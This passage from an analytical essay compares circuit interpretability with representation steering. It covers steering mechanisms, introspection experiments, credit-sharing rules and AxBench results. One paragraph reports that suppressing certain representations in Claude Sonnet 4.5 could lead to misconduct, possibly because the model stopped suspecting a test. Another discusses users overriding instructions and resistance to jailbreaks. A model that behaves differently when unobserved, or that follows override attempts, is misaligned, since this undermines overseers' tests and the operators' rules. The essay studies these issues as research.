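| Choice of tokens to read from | 8.83% |
| Information copied, including indirect effects | 64.00% |
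| Vector's direct effect on the information copied | 47.00% |
| Vector's direct effect on MLP layers | 45.17% |

Steering thus works mainly by changing what attention heads copy, not where they look. For a vector $s$, the direct contribution through head $h$ is

$$\mathrm{svv}^{h}(s)=(s\odot\gamma)\,W^{h}_{OV}$$

where $W^{h}_{OV}$ is the matrix that turns what the head reads into what it writes, $\gamma$ contains the weights of the normalisation step before it, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Apart from its scale, this contribution is the same for every prompt. When the researchers looked up which words it favoured, one head in Gemma produced synonyms of "forbidden" for all three kinds of vector. One of these vectors had seemed meaningless when they looked up its words directly.

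In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) rewarded correct answers to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. It worked mainly by making the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Starting the answer with "To", without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier worked in a more complicated way, through the MLP layer and the final choice of words, but it also left the attention patterns almost unchanged.

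Other researchers have looked for the mechanism behind Lindsey's results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B and used transcoders to trace how the model detects them:

1. The injected vector activates many features in the next few layers, which the paper calls evidence carriers. Some respond to particular concepts, and others are more general.
2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers. These gates normally push the model to answer "No".
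3. With the gates suppressed, the model can report the injection.

Undoing the suppression of the gates reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their suppressed state into runs without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates are therefore important for detection but don't fully explain it. Naming the injected concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

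The account also explains why reversing a concept vector in Lindsey's study triggered detection about as often as the original vector did. That result was odd because, if the model had relied on a single direction, reversing the vector should have reversed the reading. In Gemma, the main gate became less active when the researchers pushed strongly in either direction. The two studies used different models, but a gate of this kind would produce the pattern Lindsey saw.

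Findings differ on which components language models use to detect an injection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traces this ability to a small circuit of attention heads that recurs in three model families. In Gemma 3 27B, however, no single head seemed to matter, and disabling whole attention layers had little effect. Both findings could be correct for the models and tests they cover, but neither yet shows how language models in general detect an injection.

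### Have circuit explanations improved steering?

So far, these explanations have simplified steering more often than they have improved it. Cheng and colleagues set 85% to 96% of the entries in their steering vectors to zero, and the sparser vectors worked almost as well as the originals. The researchers hope their results will lead to more precise steering that does less harm to text quality. They tested only refusal, so other behaviours may work differently.

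Sinii and colleagues found a simpler substitute for one kind of steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, starting the answer with "Step" worked better than the last-layer vector when the model always chose its most likely next word. This is a practical benefit of an explanation, although its users would type a word rather than change the activations.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also achieved its large improvement in detecting injected concepts without using its circuit analysis. It trained an extra vector on examples of correct answers, which required no knowledge of gates or evidence carriers. The vector raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points on 100 new concepts, with no false alarms. The circuit analysis helped afterwards, by suggesting that the vector mostly strengthened an ability the model already had.

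Circuit analysis can also help decide where to steer. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied models that make mistakes when closing brackets, and compared attention heads chosen by circuit analysis with those chosen by its own ranking method, RASteer. In models with more than a billion parameters, steering either set worked about equally well. In CodeLlama, steering five heads from either list gave perfect accuracy on one task, and the two lists shared three of the five. In smaller models, steering the heads chosen by circuit analysis did not reliably improve performance.

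### What only circuit research promises

Despite these overlaps, only circuit researchers promise to explain how a model carries out a computation. A successful steering experiment shows that changing a direction changes the output, but many different intermediate steps could produce that effect. Similarly, warming a room by turning up the thermostat shows that the dial controls the heating, but not whether the house has a boiler or a heat pump.

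In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic's researchers showed that suppressing certain representations could lead to misconduct. They acknowledged that they did not know why, and suggested that methods for finding circuits might explain it. If suppressing the representations made the model stop suspecting a test, the result would be a warning about its behaviour outside tests. The warning would be much weaker if the suppression merely damaged the model's reasoning, which Anthropic considered possible in at least one case.

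Hendrycks and Hiscott can reply that this circuit work is promising but not yet a result. The Qwen circuit behind refusal steering has about 16,100 connections, far more than anyone could hold in mind, and knowing which connections matter doesn't tell us what each one computes. Many steps in the gate account are also still vague. The model has hundreds of thousands of potential evidence carriers, and disabling the most important ones had only a modest effect.

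The two traditions also address different questions, and the same people can work on both. Lindsey's steering experiment established that a model can sometimes detect an injected vector, and circuit analysis began to explain how by identifying gates and evidence carriers. Anthropic researchers worked on both results, and finding the gates required steering the model.

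## Dividing the credit

Some results, such as the steering tests in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, relied on methods from both circuit research and representation engineering. Scoring the fields separately requires a rule for dividing the value of these results between them. The available rules give different answers, and two of them depend on what would have happened if one of the fields had never existed.

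### Four rules

Under a priority rule, whoever published an idea first gets all the credit for it. Dates are easy to check, but those who later made the idea work get no credit. Credit for adding difference vectors to neural networks would also go to Anders Larsen's group, who did this with an image generator in 2015, so neither circuit research nor RepE would get any.

If credit follows authorship, it goes to the people who produced a result and, through them, to their field. RepE then keeps all the credit for its 2023 results, however much they borrowed from circuit research. This rule won't help much, because the dispute is about borrowing and the rule ignores it.

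Under a but-for rule, a contributor gets credit for whatever would be missing without them. Courts use a similar test to decide whether somebody caused a loss. The but-for contribution of circuit research is the value of everything the two fields produced, minus the value of what steering researchers would have produced if circuit research had not existed.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, is an average. Imagine that the contributors join a project one at a time, and note how much value each of them adds on joining. The amount usually depends on who is already there, so the rule repeats the calculation for every possible order of joining and gives each contributor the average. It is the only rule that meets all of these conditions:

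- The shares add up to the total value.
- Contributors who would add the same amount to any group get equal shares.
- A contributor who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the same people work on two projects, each person's share of the combined value is the sum of their shares in the two.

### A worked example

Let $v(C)$ be the value that circuit research would produce alone, $v(S)$ the value that steering research would produce alone, and $v(C,S)$ the value they produce together. Separate scores are exact if

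$$v(C,S)=v(C)+v(S)$$

If neither field adds to or duplicates the other's results, each field's stand-alone value, but-for contribution and Shapley share are all the same, so the choice of rule doesn't affect how much credit it gets.

Suppose circuit research alone would be worth 1, steering alone would be worth 6, and the two together would be worth 10. Together the fields would produce 3 more than they would separately, perhaps because an idea from one made a method in the other work better.

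| Rule | Circuits | Steering | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone value | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| But-for contribution | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 13 |
| Shapley share | (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 | (6 + 9) / 2 = 7.5 | 10 |

The stand-alone values leave out the extra 3, while the but-for contributions count it twice, because it would disappear if either field were missing. The Shapley value splits it equally. If circuit research joins first it adds 1, and if it joins second it adds 4, so its share is 2.5. For two contributors the general formula is

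$$\phi_C=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(C)+v(C,S)-v(S)\right]$$

The result changes if steering researchers would have produced 10 without any help, because they could have found every idea they needed in academic papers. The two fields together are still worth 10, so the but-for contribution of circuit research falls from 4 to 0, and its Shapley share falls from 2.5 to (1 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 0.5. The share is above 0 only because circuit research would still add 1 if it joined first.

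The two versions have the same papers, the same experiments and the same total of 10. They differ only in what steering researchers would have done without circuit research, which a historian could not observe. Yet circuit research's share is five times as large in the first version as in the second.

The example also assumes a common scale for the two fields' results. Nobody has a way to add a gain of 18 percentage points on TruthfulQA to a correct account of how induction heads work. People who care mostly about control will give circuit research a lower stand-alone value than people who care mostly about explanation. Shapley's conditions don't resolve this disagreement, because the calculation takes these values as inputs.

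### What the record can settle

History makes it hard to defend a very low value for steering alone. Subramani's group steered GPT-2 small in 2022, and Li's group developed inference-time intervention at about the same time as Turner's team developed activation addition. Since several groups reached similar methods by different routes, steering would probably have appeared even without one of them.

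It is much harder to say how soon the method would have appeared without circuit research, or how good it would have been. Timing matters because speeding up a method's arrival is still a contribution. If steering produces 2 units of value a year and circuit research brought it forward by six months, the but-for contribution of circuit research is 1 unit, rather than everything steering has achieved since. Publication dates don't show how much longer steering would otherwise have taken.

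Citation studies may offer a way to measure influence. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examined how interpretability and analysis research has affected the rest of natural language processing. Its network of 185,384 papers consisted of those published at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers they cited or were cited by. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a randomly chosen machine translation paper. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield.

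Many of those citations were only for background. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to labels from the database Semantic Scholar. But Mosbach and colleagues also looked at papers strongly influenced by the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and over a third of those from outside the subfield proposed new methods.

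They also asked 138 people in the field whether progress in language processing from 2019 to 2024 would have been slower, or impossible, without findings from interpretability and analysis, which is in effect a but-for question. Most respondents thought progress would have been slower but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability, or read more of it than of other topics, gave it less credit than the others. They may have known interpretability research better, or they may have judged it by its average paper while outsiders judged it by the few papers they had come across.

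The study has two drawbacks as evidence in the dispute over RepE. Its definition of interpretability and analysis covers any attempt to understand language models more deeply, so circuit research, probing and much of RepE fall into the same category. It can also miss influential articles on Anthropic's website or the AI Alignment Forum, where much circuit research first appeared, because it starts from two academic conferences. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the survey partly fills it, since some respondents named such articles as influences.

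Searching for papers by label causes a different problem. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes an attempt to count the literature in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Searching for "mechanistic interpretability" alone also returned research from other disciplines that study mechanisms. Adding "neural networks" removed those papers but also excluded relevant ones that did not use these terms.

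Even a complete database would record only the work that researchers chose to cite. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected complaints from academics that particular results from the mechanistic interpretability community were "not new", or that its members kept reinventing existing tools. If the complaints are fair, a citation count will credit circuit researchers with ideas that other people published first.

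### Where credit stops

A critic may object that there is no natural place to stop sharing credit. If RepE owes part of its record to circuit research, then circuit research owes part of its own to the people who studied word vectors. They built on Hinton's distributed representations, and everyone used principal component analysis, which is older than the computer. Crediting all this earlier work would leave hardly any credit for RepE and circuit research.

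A comparison of research fields can choose a start date and treat all earlier work as shared, free for either field to use. Companies do something similar in their annual accounts when they exclude opening stock, the goods already in the warehouse on the first day, from the year's profit. The comparison then covers only what each field added after the start date, so there is no need to keep tracing credit further back.

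But the result depends on the start date. If the count starts in early 2020, just before *Zoom In*, the concept directions of Mikolov, Bolukbasi and Kim belong to the common stock, and circuit research gets credit for *Toy Models of Superposition*. If it starts in October 2023, when the RepE paper came out, all four disputed ideas are already in the common stock, and circuit research could earn credit only for later contributions, such as explaining how refusal vectors work. Starting in 2012 would add academic interpretability as a third contributor with a large claim to credit.

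How we treat that third contributor can matter more than anything else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that steering research is worth 12 with the idea of concept directions and nothing without it. Suppose also that either circuit research or academic research can supply the idea, and that neither is worth anything alone.

| Treatment of academic research | Circuits | Academic | Steering |
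|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the history | 6 | – | 6 |
| A contributor like the others | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Part of the common stock | 0 | – | 12 |

These are Shapley shares. Three contributors can join in six orders, and circuit research adds 12 in only one of them, when steering comes first and academic research comes last, so its average is 12 / 6 = 2. If academic research is in the common stock, the idea is already available to steering and circuit research adds nothing. If circuit researchers and RepE's supporters never mention academic interpretability in their debate, they will probably use the top row without having chosen it.

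In the middle case, the but-for rule gives both circuit research and academics zero credit, because either would have produced the idea without the other. Yet steering would be worth nothing if both were missing. This is a known weakness of but-for tests when each of two causes is enough on its own, and one of the better reasons to prefer the Shapley value for sharing out credit.

A start date can be correct only for a particular question. Someone judging whether the money spent on circuit research since 2020 was well spent should start in 2020, because the word-vector papers would have existed without that money. A historian asking where RepE came from has no reason to stop at 2020.

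### Past credit and the next grant

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott write that the attention given to mechanistic interpretability should be "helped or harmed by its track record". They argue directly from the field's past results to the resources it should get in future. People who defend circuit research by pointing to its contributions to RepE often argue the same way for the opposite conclusion.

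A funder needs to know what the next grant would add, but a field's record measures only the total or average return on past spending. Suppose one field has produced 40 units of value from \$10 million and another has produced 10 units from the same amount. If the first field's easy discoveries are now used up, another \$1 million might produce 1 unit there, but 3 units in the second field, where researchers have just gained a better tool. The next \$1 million should then go to the second field, even though its record is worse.

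If funding for circuit research were cut, people who steer models could still use its published ideas, including *Toy Models of Superposition*. Even if RepE owed its entire success to that paper, this would be a reason for further funding only if circuit research seemed likely to produce another paper as useful.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan similarly distinguished accepting a research tradition from pursuing it. He thought scientists should base acceptance on how many problems each tradition has solved overall, and pursuit on how fast it has been solving them lately. A young tradition may therefore be worth pursuing long before anyone should accept it. Hendrycks and Hiscott add up the returns of more than a decade, which suits a decision about acceptance, but they use the total to decide what people should pursue.

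Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion could still be right. Past results are evidence about future ones, and a funder who has seen many disappointments should expect more unless something has changed. They also argue, independently of that record, that a huge model cannot have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If that is true, it bears on the next grant more directly than any list of failures, and giving circuit research credit for RepE would not answer it.

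A funder doesn't need Shapley shares either, because nobody has to divide the credit and the figures for the two fields need not add up to a total. If steering research will continue anyway, the funder needs to estimate the but-for contribution of a future grant, which is what more circuit research would add when steering already exists, and compare it with other uses of the money. One respondent to the survey by Mosbach and colleagues complained that its questions ignored this comparison. The respondent pointed out that research may have some positive effect without being the best thing to pursue with limited time and resources.

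### Scoring methods instead of fields

Many of these difficulties disappear when methods are scored on the same task, rather than research traditions being scored as a whole. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this for twelve ways of steering a model, including prompting and fine-tuning. It used two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested activation methods at two layers of each.

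The 500 concepts for each layer came from labels that an automated system had given to sparse-autoencoder features. Another language model wrote 72 responses expressing each concept, to go with 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model. Most of the methods learned from these examples, but the autoencoders were already trained.

The first test, detection, required a method to pick out passages containing the concept. To make this harder, some of the other passages used a related word in a different sense. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

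In the steering test, the model had to answer ten everyday instructions while also working the concept into its answers. An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. Wu and colleagues combined the three marks with the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and if any mark is zero, the whole score is zero. A method therefore scores zero if its output mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question. For the activation methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and measured the result on the other half.

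| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting, which belongs to neither tradition, did best at steering on AxBench. Sparse autoencoders, the best-known tool of circuit research, did badly at both tasks. Linear artificial tomography, the reading method from the original RepE paper, also did badly at both, so the results don't favor either field.

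The test may have understated how well RepE's method works. Wu and colleagues paired the activations at random before subtracting them, so many pairs contained two examples of the same kind. Zou and colleagues used opposed prompts for honesty, which leave much less unrelated variation in the differences. The simple difference between averages is also closer than tomography to what most people now do when they steer, and it beat the autoencoder at both tasks.

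Again, methods that were good at detecting a concept were not always good at steering towards it. The linear probe was among the best at detection and among the worst at steering, as Zou and colleagues had found with logistic regression. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose autoencoder features, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The detection test may also have been too easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, helped by recurring wording in the AI-written examples.

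### Later reruns of AxBench

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) soon improved the score of the existing autoencoders without training new ones. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, they argued that AxBench had used the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly affect what the model writes, and few do both. One feature in Gemma was highly active on the word "primary". When they amplified it, the model wrote as usual or, at high strength, repeated "school" over and over. Amplifying a feature for hair in a later layer made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

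Each feature received an output score based on whether amplifying it during one neutral prompt made its associated words more likely. Keeping only features with high scores raised the steering score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546. The comparison with other methods slightly favors the filtered features, because the filter drops concepts whose features steer poorly, while the other methods' published scores cover all 500 concepts.

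The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished research programmes whose repairs lead to new predictions from those whose repairs only explain failures away. By that standard this was a good repair, because the output score predicted which features would steer well and requires no examples of the concept. It is less clear who should get the credit. The tool came from circuit research, but Belinkov, who helped repair it, comes from academic interpretability.

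The labels were part of the problem too. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) took its labels from tags, such as "baseball", that people had attached to their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, and matched each tag with features that were active on the posts carrying it. On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels and remained ahead.

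Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the AI judge made mistakes, including giving zeros to texts that plainly matched the label. They still don't recommend autoencoder steering for practical use. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model, and think its value lies in confirming what a feature represents.

The largest gains came from training the steering vectors directly. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of answers to train a vector to make the model prefer the answer with the concept when they added the vector, and the ordinary answer when they removed its direction. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the strength along with the direction. They changed only four tokens of the prompt and did not intervene while the model wrote its answer.

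| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 |
| Vector trained on pairs of answers | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| Autoencoder, features filtered by output score | – | 0.546 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Autoencoder, original test | 0.177 | 0.191 |

Trained vectors overtook prompting on the smaller model but not on the larger one. This pattern doesn't hold for every model. On Gemma-3-27B, prompting scored 1.547, compared with 1.269 for the vector trained on pairs of answers, but on Qwen2.5-32B the four-token vector scored 1.102 and prompting scored 1.060.

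In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how prompts change a model's activations. They found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and only slightly at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. They then trained vectors to imitate the prompt's uneven pattern, and the best of these compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

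### What a fixed task leaves out

AxBench penalises a steered model for ignoring the question or writing badly, but not for losing other abilities, and those losses can be severe. In a small test of school mathematics, Bao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B answered 97% of the questions correctly without steering and 93% when a prompt told it to include an unrelated concept. Adding a trained vector at every token reduced accuracy to about 7%. The four-token vector reduced it only to 79%, still well below prompting.

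The broadest rerun, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), accounts for such losses. It compared 23 methods on 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaking. On both Gemma models tested, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. One of Heyman and Vandeputte's methods was among those with both a stronger effect and more side effects. As of October 2026, steering can therefore beat prompting on AxBench's own score, but not when side effects are also counted.

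Other omissions favour prompting. A user who tells the model to disregard its instructions can easily override a prompt, but not a vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules that a user tried to talk the model out of following. With Gemma-3-27B, a prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275 and the trained vector scored 0.734. Prompting had been better at keeping a concept out of the same model's answers when there was no attack.

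The choice of concepts also matters. Many are narrow and concern particular words because they come from autoencoder labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the concepts are not organised by subject or level of detail, and that the instructions are a general sample, not questions designed to test a particular concept. A method that is good at making a model mention apple trees may be poor at making it honest, and honesty is closer to what RepE's developers set out to control.

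AxBench also names every concept in advance, so autoencoders get no credit for finding unexpected features, and no method gets credit for explaining how the model produced its answer. Separate benchmarks can test some of this. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) describes one called MIB, by Aaron Mueller and others, which tests how well methods locate circuits and the places where a model stores particular variables. Autoencoder features did worse than supervised methods there too. But MIB and AxBench measure different things, so adding their scores together would again require someone to decide how much weight to give explanation.
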